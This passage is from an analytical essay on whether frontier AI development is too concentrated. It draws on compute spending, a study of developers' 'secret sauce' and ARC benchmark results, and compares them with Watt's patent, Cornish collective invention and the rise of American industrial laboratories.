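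Spending has grown a lot since then. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI expected the worldwide total to approach $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output.

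Developers also have to commit much of this money before they earn it. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had raised $141 billion and committed itself to roughly $800 billion of compute (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its next filing, a few days later, showed commitments of more than $895 billion, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. The company warned investors that its computing contracts run for years while many of its customers can leave at any time. A newcomer would have to ask investors to take the same risk without Anthropic's revenue.

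Even a newcomer with enough money might have to wait for power and chips. In the United States, getting permission to connect a new power plant to the grid typically takes about five years. Chips are scarce too, and the price of renting them rose by about 30% in early 2026. As Marciniak points out, a company that already owns a cloud business can reserve chips for itself, spread the cost over many services and build its model into software that people already use.

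Research staff are harder to count than chips. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that they accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing the models it examined, against 47–67% for hardware. Anthropic's total workforce can be roughly estimated from its revenue. In May 2026 the company was earning about $14 million a year per employee, and its annualized revenue that spring was $30–45 billion, which implies two or three thousand employees, by no means all of them researchers. Meisenzahl and Mokyr thought that "a few thousand individuals" may have played a crucial role in British invention. The two cases may therefore differ less in the number of inventive people than in the number of budgets.

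Staying slightly behind the leaders is much cheaper. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that publish most of their models, spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over about a year, or 3–4% of OpenAI's 2024 figure. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can skip many failed experiments because they learn what works from papers, rumours and the leaders' models. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. The share was 23% at MiniMax, 12% at Z.ai and 10% at OpenAI, but MiniMax's falls to about 12% without one family of models, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Despite its small budget, Z.ai's best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by only six to seven months in cybersecurity skills in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

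### Compute or "secret sauce"?

A few companies might also lead because they know something that others don't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate this from the effect of scale. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and worked out each model's training compute with the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Then they fitted this equation:

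ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, adjusted for lucky guesses. It is zero at a score of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. The period term captures techniques that spread to everyone, and the developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

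The estimate of b is 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model from 30% to about 49%. The other terms can also be converted into compute. Models from the last part of the period scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than equally large models from the first part. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10 to the power of 0.877 is about 7.5, so shared progress was worth 7.5 times as much compute.

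At the frontier, scale explains 80–90% of performance. The best model early in the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% with about 5,000 times as much training compute. The total gain was 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The remaining factor subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

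Developers' proprietary methods do affect how well their models perform, but they matter more away from the frontier. They explain 14–18% of the differences in performance among models, and up to 34% in some narrower samples. Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, 2.3 times as efficiently. Within the same company, models near the top were about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Even experienced developers apparently can't be sure how well a given model will turn out.

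The compute needed to reach lower scores fell sharply. In early 2023 a Google model scored 16.6%, and a later Nvidia model scored 18.0% with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Shared techniques and company techniques contributed about equally to this 50-fold fall. The fall is nearly 8,000-fold if the comparison includes small developers. These figures may overstate the gain in efficiency, though. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the possible company techniques, and a small model that learns from a large one benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total.

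The 80–90% figure for frontier models is less certain than it sounds. Leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so many of the figures for closed models are outside estimates, although the result holds without them. The developer effects for OpenAI and Anthropic are so imprecise that they could be zero or very large, so the secret sauce is poorly measured at two of the companies where it matters most. Some of the gains that the equation attributes to compute also required ideas, since researchers had to work out how to train a model 5,000 times larger efficiently.

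The data also end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. Adding the ten that were available lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though scale remained the largest factor. The leading models of 2026 are all reasoning models, so the same percentages may no longer hold. Even so, the study offers a plausible explanation for the pattern in the market. A clever team without much compute can do very well below the frontier, but has little chance of reaching it.

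### Tweakers and implementers of AI?

Many more developers work below the frontier. Most of the data in the secret-sauce study came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The leaderboard covered more than 4,000 open-weight models. Many were adaptations, typically made by training somebody else's model a little further on examples from one field or language, which costs very little compared with training the original. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 of the entries to 211 base models, an average of three or four entries per base model.

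Universities have had a harder time. Marciniak cites Stanford figures showing that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. He also describes Ahmed and Wahed's study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences, which found that large technology firms and elite universities gained ground as neural networks became dominant, while lower-ranked universities lost ground. Unequal access to compute was an important reason. Cheaper small models, open weights and rented computing help academic groups somewhat, but mostly with work on models that others have built.

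The people who adapt AI models resemble the tweakers and implementers of industrial Britain in some ways. Like tweakers, they fit an existing invention to new uses, and they can survive failure. The firms that build models into the software of a bank or a hospital do much the same job as the mechanics who erected Watt's engines. The falling cost of reaching a given benchmark score also seems to come from many little-known microinventions.

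The likeness is weaker in what adapters can inspect, change and rebuild. John Kennedy could alter any part of his spinning mules, and a good mechanic could build another from scratch. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can change its parameters but can't afford to repeat the training that produced them. Adapters of a closed model can't inspect its parameters, whereas textile makers learned a great deal by taking rivals' machines apart. If the few companies that train good base models stopped releasing them, adapters could keep using the old ones but would steadily fall behind.

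It is also unclear how much of adapters' work reaches the frontier. British tweakers improved the best machines of their day, but in AI only the largest companies can check whether an adapter's technique also improves the best models. Shared progress did contribute more than twice as much as company-specific technique to the gain between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, so the leaders clearly did not rely only on their own secrets. But the period term can't show where the shared techniques came from, because an idea from a small university group would affect it in the same way as one that Google published.

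Much of the tweaking that reaches the frontier probably happens inside the large companies. In the experiments that took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, researchers tried out variations much as Smeaton did with model waterwheels. But Kennedy could adjust his own machines without anyone's approval, while a researcher at a frontier developer has to compete with colleagues for chips that a manager allocates.

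## Did the steam engine improve faster under one firm's patent or under open sharing?

Cornwall's pumping engines allow a nearly direct comparison between patent control and open sharing. Until 1800 one firm held the patent on the best engine. From 1811 many rival engineers improved it, and a monthly paper published their results. Robert Allen coined the term "collective invention" for cases like this, where rivals openly share designs and results and build on one another's work.

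Cornwall's copper and tin mines flooded constantly, and the county had no coal of its own. Ships brought coal from Wales at great expense, so mine owners cared a lot about how much an engine burned. They judged engines by "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot per bushel of coal. At a duty of 20 million, one bushel lifts 100,000 pounds of water, about 45 tonnes, 200 feet.

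### Watt's patent and the Cornish royalty

Thomas Newcomen's 1712 engine filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it with water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The next charge of steam then had to reheat the cylinder. Watt condensed the steam in a separate, cold vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. Smeaton had reached a duty of 9.45 million with an improved Newcomen engine in 1772, and Watt reached 21.6 million in 1776.

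Watt patented the separate condenser in 1769. Patents normally lasted fourteen years, but Parliament extended this one to 1800. That protection let Watt attract money from Boulton, a wealthy manufacturer with political connections. Between 1777 and 1801 the partners put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall, and the county provided over 40% of their business in the first few years.

Boulton and Watt supplied drawings, supervision and a few critical parts at cost, and the mine bought the rest elsewhere. Their profit came from a royalty of one-third of the coal saved compared with a Newcomen engine. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) puts the duty of the two old engines used as the benchmark at about 7 million.

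Suppose a mine's Watt engine had a duty of 21 million and burned 1,000 bushels a month. A benchmark engine would have burned 3,000 for the same work, so the mine saved 2,000 bushels and owed Boulton and Watt the price of a third of them, or 667 bushels. If the benchmark had been Smeaton's improved engine, the saving would have been about 1,222 bushels and the royalty the price of only 407. Watt wrote to Smeaton that "our own interest makes us except your improved engines".

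Mine owners accepted these terms at first but came to resent them. The royalty was highest in winter, when the mines pumped the most water and were least productive, and copper prices fell in the 1780s. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower, a local engineer, patented a compound engine, in which steam pushes a piston in one cylinder and then a second piston in a larger cylinder. He later found that it worked much better with a separate condenser, which he could not use without infringing Watt's patent. He asked Parliament to extend his own patent so that it would outlast Watt's, but withdrew the request when Boulton and Watt opposed it.

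Edward Bull, a more obvious pirate, built a simplified Watt engine without the usual rocking beam. Boulton and Watt sued Bull and Jonathan Hornblower's brother Jabez, but never Jonathan himself (Nuvolari 2004, *The Making of Steam Power Technology*). In 1799 the courts upheld the patent. The partners then pursued every other user of a pirate engine they could find, and all of them settled. Once the patent expired, Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from Boulton and Watt.

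### Lean's Engine Reporter

The end of the royalties did not bring immediate progress. Mine owners were content with the money they saved and neglected their engines for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to publish a monthly report on the engines' performance and chose one of their own, the highly respected Joel Lean, to compile it. *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed each engine's duty, dimensions, load, coal consumption and speed. The managers wanted to spread good practice quickly and get the engineers to compete.

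At the Wheal Prosper mine in 1812, Richard Trevithick built an engine that combined Watt's condenser with steam at much higher pressure than Watt used. He did not patent it, and other engineers adopted its layout as the standard Cornish design. Watt's engines worked at up to about 10 pounds per square inch, and Cornish engines at 30 to 50.

High pressure mattered because it allowed engineers to make much better use of expansion. If a valve shuts off the steam early in the stroke, the steam already in the cylinder keeps pushing as it expands. In an ideal engine whose steam loses pressure in proportion as it expands, the work from a given amount of steam is multiplied by

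1 + ln(final volume ÷ volume at cut-off)

Cutting off the steam at a quarter of the stroke therefore gives 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4, times as much work from the same steam. Real engines gained less. Watt had also used expansion, but his low-pressure steam soon became too weak to do much.

Most later improvements were smaller. Engineers raised the pressure slightly further, cut off the steam slightly earlier, enlarged the boilers' heating surface, improved the pumps and insulated hot parts. Pole, who studied these engines closely, found it difficult to say exactly who had made each change or when.

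Few Cornish engineers patented their work. Cornwall accounted for 12 of the 128 British steam-engine patents up to 1812, counting those of Arthur Woolf, a Cornishman then working in London. From 1813 to 1852 it accounted for only 9 of 1,007. This was partly because customers refused to pay. When Woolf returned to Cornwall in 1812 and offered his patented compound engine for a share of the fuel savings, most mine owners waited for the patent to expire in 1818. He did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823. In the early 1840s a patented engine by James Sims had the second-best duty in the county, but mine owners still avoided it.

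### Duty by decade

The table gives duty in millions. The figures up to 1798 come from scattered tests and surveys, and those for 1813 to 1838 from the Lean family's reports. The last row is Pole's summary.

| Year | Average engine | Best engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1772 | n/a | 9.45 (Smeaton) |
| 1776 | n/a | 21.6 (Watt) |
| 1788 | n/a | 26.6 |
| 1793 | 19.6 | n/a |
| 1798 | about 17 | 27.0 |
| 1813 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
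| 1820 | 28.7 | 41.3 |
| 1830 | 43.3 | 78.0 |
| 1838 | 48.7 | 84.2 |
| Early 1840s | above 50 | above 100 |

The best duty rose by 1.0% a year between 1776 and 1798, and by 2.9% a year between 1798 and 1838. Part of that difference may come from the units. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, gives the weight of a bushel as 84 pounds, but Pole understood the duties reported in the 1840s to refer to 94 pounds. If the bushel did change, the later rate falls to 2.6%.

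More importantly, the later period includes 15 years, from 1798 to 1813, when the best duty did not grow at all. From 1813 to 1838 it grew by 4.7% a year, and average duty grew by 3.7%. So progress resumed with the reports and high-pressure steam, more than a decade after the patent expired.

The result depends just as much on the starting date. If the calculation begins with Smeaton's engine of 1772, the best duty grew by 4.1% a year up to 1798, nearly as fast as in the years of open sharing. Most of that growth came from the condenser, and much of the rest from Watt's use of expansion in the 1780s. Between 1788 and 1798 the best duty rose by less than 2% in total. Watt inspected the best engine of 1798, pronounced it perfect and thought that no further improvement could be expected, but forty years later the best engine had three times its duty.

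Open sharing produced sudden gains as well as gradual ones. The best duty rose 70%, from 45.2 million in 1826 to 76.8 million in 1828. Nuvolari credits much of this to Samuel Grose, who worked out a system for insulating the engine and did not patent it. But the average engine did not reach 41.7 million until 1829, twelve years after the best one had reached almost exactly that level, even though everyone could read the results.

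The reported duties may overstate how well Cornish engines performed. Engineers had a reason to exaggerate, and the historian Bridget Howard suspects that Woolf influenced some of the reports. Mine managers also chose which engines to report, so the reported average may be higher than the true average for Cornwall. But independent experts checked disputed results in public trials. In 1827 two of Lean's sons began to publish separate reports. Howard suspects they quarrelled over accuracy, but Nuvolari thinks the reason is uncertain and finds no major change in the duties of the engines that one son took over. Outsiders were more sceptical. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, a figure the average Cornish engine had already passed.

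### Did the patent hold back progress?

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that Watt's patent slowed the steam engine's development. In passages quoted in Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay*, they point out that few steam engines were built while the patent lasted and that many innovations appeared just after it expired. They infer that Watt's competitors had waited for it to expire, and suggest that the patent set back the Industrial Revolution by a decade or two. Nuvolari also concludes that the patent did great harm to innovation in steam power.

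Selgin and Turner's *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) accuses Boldrin and Levine of distorting the historical record. According to *Intellectual Steam* (2010), a summary of the dispute by Organizations and Markets, Selgin and Turner argue that the law of the time did not allow patents on general ideas, so Watt's patent covered only a specific device, the condenser. Nuvolari describes a much broader patent. During the Bull case, Watt claimed in the Bristol newspapers that it covered six features, including steam pressure on the piston and the use of grease to keep the piston tight.

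In their later paper *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, Selgin and Turner (2011) accept that high-pressure steam developed only after 1800, but they attribute this to causes other than Watt's patent, especially the widespread belief that high-pressure steam was too dangerous. They add that the patent may even have helped, because it gave Trevithick a reason to revive the old idea of high-pressure steam as a way around it.

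Their argument is persuasive for high-pressure engines that release their steam into the air, because these need no condenser. It is weaker for the Cornish engine, which combined high pressure with a separate condenser. Even under a narrow reading of the patent, nobody could lawfully have built that engine before 1800 without permission from Boulton and Watt.

Historians disagree about whether Boulton and Watt would have licensed the invention to engineers who wanted to improve it. Nuvolari describes an absolute refusal. Bottomley's *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* (2021) uses new archival material to argue that the partners were reluctant to sue and were ultimately willing to license. If they became willing only after years of dispute, some engineers would still have been discouraged.

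It is also unclear how much the patent blocked in practice. Hornblower's finished engine was only about as good as Watt's, because using steam twice gains little at low pressure. Around 1785 he discussed high-pressure steam with Davies Gilbert, a Cornish man of science, but nothing came of it. Either the patent or fear of explosions could explain why.

The Cornish record only partly supports Boldrin and Levine's argument. Cornish engineers took out six steam patents between 1802 and 1810, compared with two in the previous two decades, which fits the idea that they had been waiting for Watt's patent to expire. Yet duty did not improve until after 1811. The patent is even less likely to have delayed the whole Industrial Revolution, because animals, wind and water still supplied most of Britain's power at the start of the nineteenth century.

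The case against the patent is strongest for the years Parliament added. The original term would have ended in 1783, and Watt's pumping engines improved very little in the patent's last decade. But without the extension, Boulton might not have paid for the engine's slow and costly development. Bottomley regards the condenser as an almost ideal example of how patents encourage inventors to develop and sell new technology. The patent may well have helped produce Watt's great advance and then slowed the improvements that followed.

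### What else changed after 1800

Even the contrast between 1776–1798 and 1813–1838 does not isolate the effect of open sharing, because Trevithick's engine appeared within about a year of the first reports and Woolf came back to Cornwall at the same time. High-pressure steam would probably have raised duty without any publication, though perhaps more slowly and in fewer mines.

Some of the early growth was only recovery from neglect. In 1811 three engines at the Dolcoath mine had duties of 13, 8 and 8 million, far below what Watt's engines had achieved in the 1790s. By 1827 they had reached 45, 35 and nearly 30 million. John Lean, one of Joel's sons, blamed the earlier low duties on careless engineers and enginemen.

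Cornish mining also expanded rapidly, and as mines bought more engines, engineers had more chances to try new designs. Duty slowly declined when the industry shrank after the 1850s. Boulton and Watt had turned most of their attention to engines for driving factory machinery well before 1800, and duty does not measure what they achieved there.

Lancashire provides a rough check, since Watt's patent expired there too and nobody set up a similar reporter. In 1841 Benjamin Hick of Bolton was selling an ordinary low-pressure mill engine that burned 14 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, a duty of about 13 million, when the Cornish average was above 50 million. His high-pressure compound engine burned 5 pounds, a duty of about 37 million. The comparison is unfair to Lancashire because mill engines had to run smoothly, which limited the use of expansion, and cheap local coal made efficiency less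 valuable. But Nuvolari calculates that by 1841 the compound engine was worth buying at any coal price above about one shilling a ton, which was less than even waste coal cost at a pit. The patent's expiry had evidently not been enough to make mill owners adopt better engines quickly.

### When rivals share

Allen (1983), in *Collective invention*, drew the idea from the iron industry of Cleveland in north-east England between 1850 and 1875. Firms there used engineering societies, journals and visits to tell competitors how they had built their blast furnaces and how well these performed. If one firm's taller furnace used less fuel, the next firm could build one slightly taller. Furnaces steadily grew taller and the air blown into them hotter, which reduced fuel use and costs.

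Many ironmakers in Cleveland had a reason to help their competitors, because they also owned iron mines or mining rights, and better furnaces raised the value of all the ore in the district. Nuvolari, in *Open source software development*, finds the same kind of common interest in Cornwall. Investors there usually divided a mine into 64 shares and often held shares in several mines, so they gained when a neighbour's engine improved.

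Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, add that sharing may cost an innovator very little while an older technology is still in use. Suppose old furnaces make iron for 50 shillings a ton, and new ones for 40 plus 4 in capital costs. As long as the market needs some iron from the old furnaces, the price stays at 50 or higher, and the owner of a new furnace earns at least 6 shillings a ton whether or not a neighbour has one. Once new furnaces can supply everyone, competition pushes the price down to 44 and the extra profit disappears. This may explain why many episodes of sharing were temporary.

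Sharing also depended on results that everyone could see. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, so a good duty in the *Reporter* advertised an engineer's skill. The engineers did not manufacture the engines and could earn a living from their reputations without controlling their designs. Published results were especially useful because no theory could yet predict how an engine or a furnace would perform, and engineers learned mostly by comparing existing ones.

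Trials also had to be cheap. Engines and furnaces were expensive, but a firm already planning to build one could try a small change for little extra money. Cornish engineers could also adjust engines that were already running. The duty of one Boulton and Watt engine at the Stray Park mine rose from 16 to 32 million within three years of the engine entering the reports.

Rivalry strained the arrangement even in Cornwall. William West, a leading engineer, was unhappy with the reported duties and moved all his engines to a competing reporter that ran from 1847 to 1858. In Manchester, steam users founded an association in 1855 with Lean's reports as a model, but it identified firms only by number unless they agreed to be named, and few joined. Mill owners could not gain from a competitor's better boiler the way a Cornish investor with shares in several mines could.

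Allen speculated that collective invention was probably the most important source of inventions in the nineteenth century. This is hard to establish because most known cases were local and short-lived. Lyon's silk industry, which shared its techniques, outlasted London's, which relied on patents and secrecy. But Birmingham's metal trades also relied on patents and secrecy, and they were among the most inventive in Britain. Most of their inventions were new designs for consumer goods, which built on one another less than Cornish engines did.

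## Do many independent inventors find more than a few large laboratories?

Cornish engineers made progress partly because many of them tried different changes and everyone could copy the best. A simple model shows how much the number of inventors matters in such a search. Each inventor has one idea, whose value is drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and everyone adopts the best idea.

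Values are easiest to measure in standard deviations above the average idea. For n independent inventors, the expected value of the best idea is

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where x runs over all possible values. Here φ(x) is the probability density that one inventor's idea has the value x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 inventors all do worse. Multiplying by n allows for the fact that any of them could be the winner. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general version that also covers the second-best draw, the third-best and so on.

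Computers have to evaluate the integral numerically, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a close approximation for anything from two draws to 100 million:

E(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

The logarithm of a logarithm grows extremely slowly, so returns diminish fast.

| Independent inventors | Expected best idea | Expected number of ideas above 2 |
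|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 228 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 22,750 |

Suppose each inventor has one idea for altering an engine, and these ideas save no fuel on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of five ideas would save about 6%, the best of 100 about 13% and the best of 10,000 about 19%. With 2,000 times as many inventors, the best idea would therefore save roughly three times as much fuel. Compute among the leading American companies is about as concentrated as it would be among five equal-sized developers, and 10,000 is not far above the 8,328 patentees Hanlon identified in Britain.

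That comparison suits problems where only the best idea matters. But many microinventions can be used together, since an engine can have both better insulation and a better valve. For these, the last column of the table is a better guide. The number of very good ideas grows in proportion to the number of inventors, so ten thousand inventors would produce 228, while five would usually produce none. Some of the 228 would be duplicates, and people would have to hear about the rest to use them.

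The bell curve may also understate the value of having many inventors, because it makes extreme successes very rare. If the chance of an idea being worth more than x instead falls in proportion to 1/x², the expected value of the best idea grows roughly with the square root of the number of inventors. On average, the best idea from 10,000 inventors would then be worth more than 40 times the best from five. The case for having many inventors therefore depends heavily on how uneven the value of ideas is, which nobody knows in advance in a new field.

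### What a larger budget buys

Five laboratories could still match 10,000 workshops if their average idea were about 2.7 standard deviations better, which is the gap between 3.85 and 1.16 in the table. That is a large difference, but excellent staff and equipment might provide part of it. Laboratories could also take on riskier projects, whose results vary more. If their ideas were no better on average but varied 3.3 times as much, the best of five would again equal the best of 10,000.

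The most important advantage of a large budget is that it can pay for very expensive tests. Suppose 10,000 workshops split $10 billion equally, and five laboratories split the same amount. Each workshop has $1 million and each laboratory has $2 billion. If a test costs $100,000, both groups can afford 100,000 tests, and the only difference is who chooses them. If a test costs $500 million, the laboratories can afford 20 in total, but no workshop can afford even one.

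Testing a technique for frontier AI is cheap on a small model but very expensive at full scale. Many people could therefore propose techniques and rule out the weak ones, while only a few companies could test the rest at full scale.

### Exploring and exploiting

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who wrote the IMF article on control of AI, thinks the better arrangement changes as a technology matures. In his view, decentralised systems are better at exploring when nobody yet knows which direction is right, because separate groups can try several at once. Centralised systems are good at exploiting methods that people already understand.

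Frey's clearest case is the Soviet computer industry. Nikita Khrushchev's government tried to build an equivalent of Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. The country had plenty of scientific talent, but officials in Moscow directed the work. In California, engineers moved between start-ups that ran competing experiments. Frey draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that planners' main difficulty was gathering local knowledge rather than processing data. Soviet planners could manage standardised production, but they had no benchmark for judging a factory's performance when the technology was uncertain.

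Japan did much better with a coordinated system for a time. Japanese manufacturers could own shares in their suppliers, which American antitrust law discouraged, and the two shared technical knowledge closely. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. About two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving production processes, while American companies put most of theirs into new products. Frey argues that the same coordination held Japan back when the most valuable innovations moved from hardware to software.

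He credits antitrust policy for much of the American lead in software. The government pressed IBM to sell its software separately from its hardware, and broke up the telephone company AT&T shortly before the commercial internet took off. Outsiders could then build new products without asking one dominant company for permission.

These cases are suggestive, but they differ in much more than the number of people free to experiment. Soviet factories had no competitive market to sell into. Japan had several large electronics companies that competed hard, so it was "centralised" in a much weaker sense than the Soviet Union. It is also easier to tell afterwards than at the time whether a technology needed exploring or exploiting. Someone who watched Japanese manufacturers overtake American ones in 1980 could reasonably have expected the same strengths to succeed in computing, and Frey says eminent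 observers did expect this.

### The evidence from the ARC puzzles

Frey applied the argument to AI in September 2025. Language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024, he wrote, yet still scored only about 5% on ARC, a reasoning test. The computer scientist François Chollet designed the test around visual puzzles that a solver can't have seen before. Leaner methods such as program search, in which software looks for a short program that solves the puzzle, had scored above 20%. Frey concluded that AI needed a wider range of experiments more than it needed larger models.

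The 5% figure, which matches the 2024 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, was already out of date. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles and later released a different version, but ARC Prize still called the result a step-function increase in capability. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

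Independent teams also made rapid progress. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prize's open competition raised the best score on its private puzzles from 33% to 55.5% that year. In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best entry scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) adds that all the winning entries are open source and run offline. They therefore could not call a leading company's closed model, though some may have contained open-weight models that a well-funded company had trained.

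ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver into small interactive worlds without giving it the rules or the goal. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in September at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% with a set-up adapted for it. The scores aren't strictly comparable because competition entries and commercial models face different sets of puzzles, but they suggest that outsiders can stay close to the largest companies when attempts are cheap and results are easy to score.

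Frey was also right that more than scale was needed. A reasoning model works differently from the ever-larger language models he criticised. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on scale, notes with some satisfaction that GPT-6 Astra writes down compact symbolic models of the worlds it explores. Marcus had argued for symbolic models for nearly a decade, but he cautions that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust this ability is.

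But OpenAI, which has one of the largest concentrations of computing power in the world, built both o3 and GPT-6 Astra. The ARC results therefore support Frey's claims that progress requires new methods and that small teams can find some of them, but they contradict his inference that large developers mostly refine what is already known.

### When American invention moved into the laboratory

The United States went through a similar change of organisation a century ago, and patents from that period allow a larger test. In 1885 the head of the patent department at American Bell, a forerunner of AT&T, wrote that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". At the time, American companies mostly bought inventions from outsiders. German dye makers had already set up research laboratories, and many American companies did the same after the First World War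 exposed American dependence on German chemicals.

Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, digitised half a million pages of patent yearbooks covering about 1.6 million patents. They matched about 46% of the inventors to census records and used surveys of industrial laboratories to identify patent owners that ran one. They counted a patent as novel if no earlier patent had the same combination of technology classes, which outside contractors had assigned to each patent. For example, the first patent to combine wood turning with a class of electrical equipment would count as novel.

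The share of novel patents fell in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then rose quickly from 1920 to 1950 in all six broad fields of technology. Between 1856 and 1945, an average of 5.4% of patents contained a new combination of classes, out of 474 main patent classes. Patents by teams in companies with laboratories were 3.3 percentage points more likely to contain one than patents by lone, unaffiliated inventors who weren't engineers. Patents by teams outside companies were no more likely to contain one than patents by those lone inventors.

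Laboratories also changed who worked together. Nineteenth-century partners were often relatives, or a skilled machinist and a less skilled operative. In the 1920s, partnerships between two engineers, or between a chemist and a chemical engineer, became more typical. By the 1940s, engineers made up only 0.7% of the workforce but produced a quarter of all patents. Laboratory teams worked together repeatedly and over longer distances. Hartog and colleagues think organised teamwork was the laboratories' main contribution, since engineers in laboratories were only slightly more likely than their colleagues to patent new combinations.

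Many people lost their place as invention moved into companies and laboratories. In the 1940s, women's share of laboratory inventors was about one-seventh of their share of independent inventors, and their share across all patents was below 2%. The share of foreign-born inventors also fell much faster in companies and laboratories than outside them. If these people would have had different ideas from the engineers who replaced them, the laboratories lost some variety that a count of new combinations can't measure.

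Hartog and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations. Companies may have opened laboratories in the fields where new combinations were easiest to find, and allowing for differences between broad fields reduces the advantage of teams by about a third. A new combination may also be worthless. Still, patents that another research group had classed as breakthroughs, based on their text, were 84% more likely to contain a new combination, so the measure captures something important.

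The surveys list 7,990 laboratories, so this evidence does not show that a few inventors find more than many. American invention had moved from individuals into thousands of organisations, which is closer to industrial Britain than to frontier AI. The advantage also shrank after 1945, and in the last quarter of the century company teams were less likely than independent teams to patent new combinations. One possible reason is that larger teams are harder to coordinate, since a team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to coordinate and a team of 100 has 4,950.

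Bell Labs, AT&T's laboratory, is a better precedent for a frontier developer. AT&T's telephone monopoly let it pay for research that might take decades to become useful, and Bell Labs employed eleven Nobel prize winners and invented the transistor. This complicates Frey's claim that the break-up of AT&T was one reason for American success. But in 1956, to keep its monopoly, AT&T agreed to license all its existing patents free of charge to American applicants. Many other companies then found uses for the transistor and built the industry that became Silicon Valley.

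In Complexity Science Hub's *Industrial Research Labs Were Invented in Europe*, Frank Neffke, one of the researchers, sees a familiar pattern in AI, where many of the most important recent breakthroughs have come from technology companies' laboratories. Harvard's *Industrial research labs powered the golden age of U.S. innovation* lists as an open question whether these laboratories are again producing radical rather than incremental inventions.

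### What saloons did for patents

The parallel-search model treats each inventor's idea as a separate draw, but people often get ideas from talking to one another. *Bar Talk* (Andrews 2021) estimates how much this matters by studying what happened when American states closed their saloons in the years before national Prohibition.

Many saloons catered to a single trade, with names such as Mechanics' Exchange, and workers from different companies met there to talk about their work. When a state banned alcohol, counties that had allowed saloons lost them. Andrews compares these counties with counties in the same state that were already dry. Patenting had followed similar trends in both groups before the ban.

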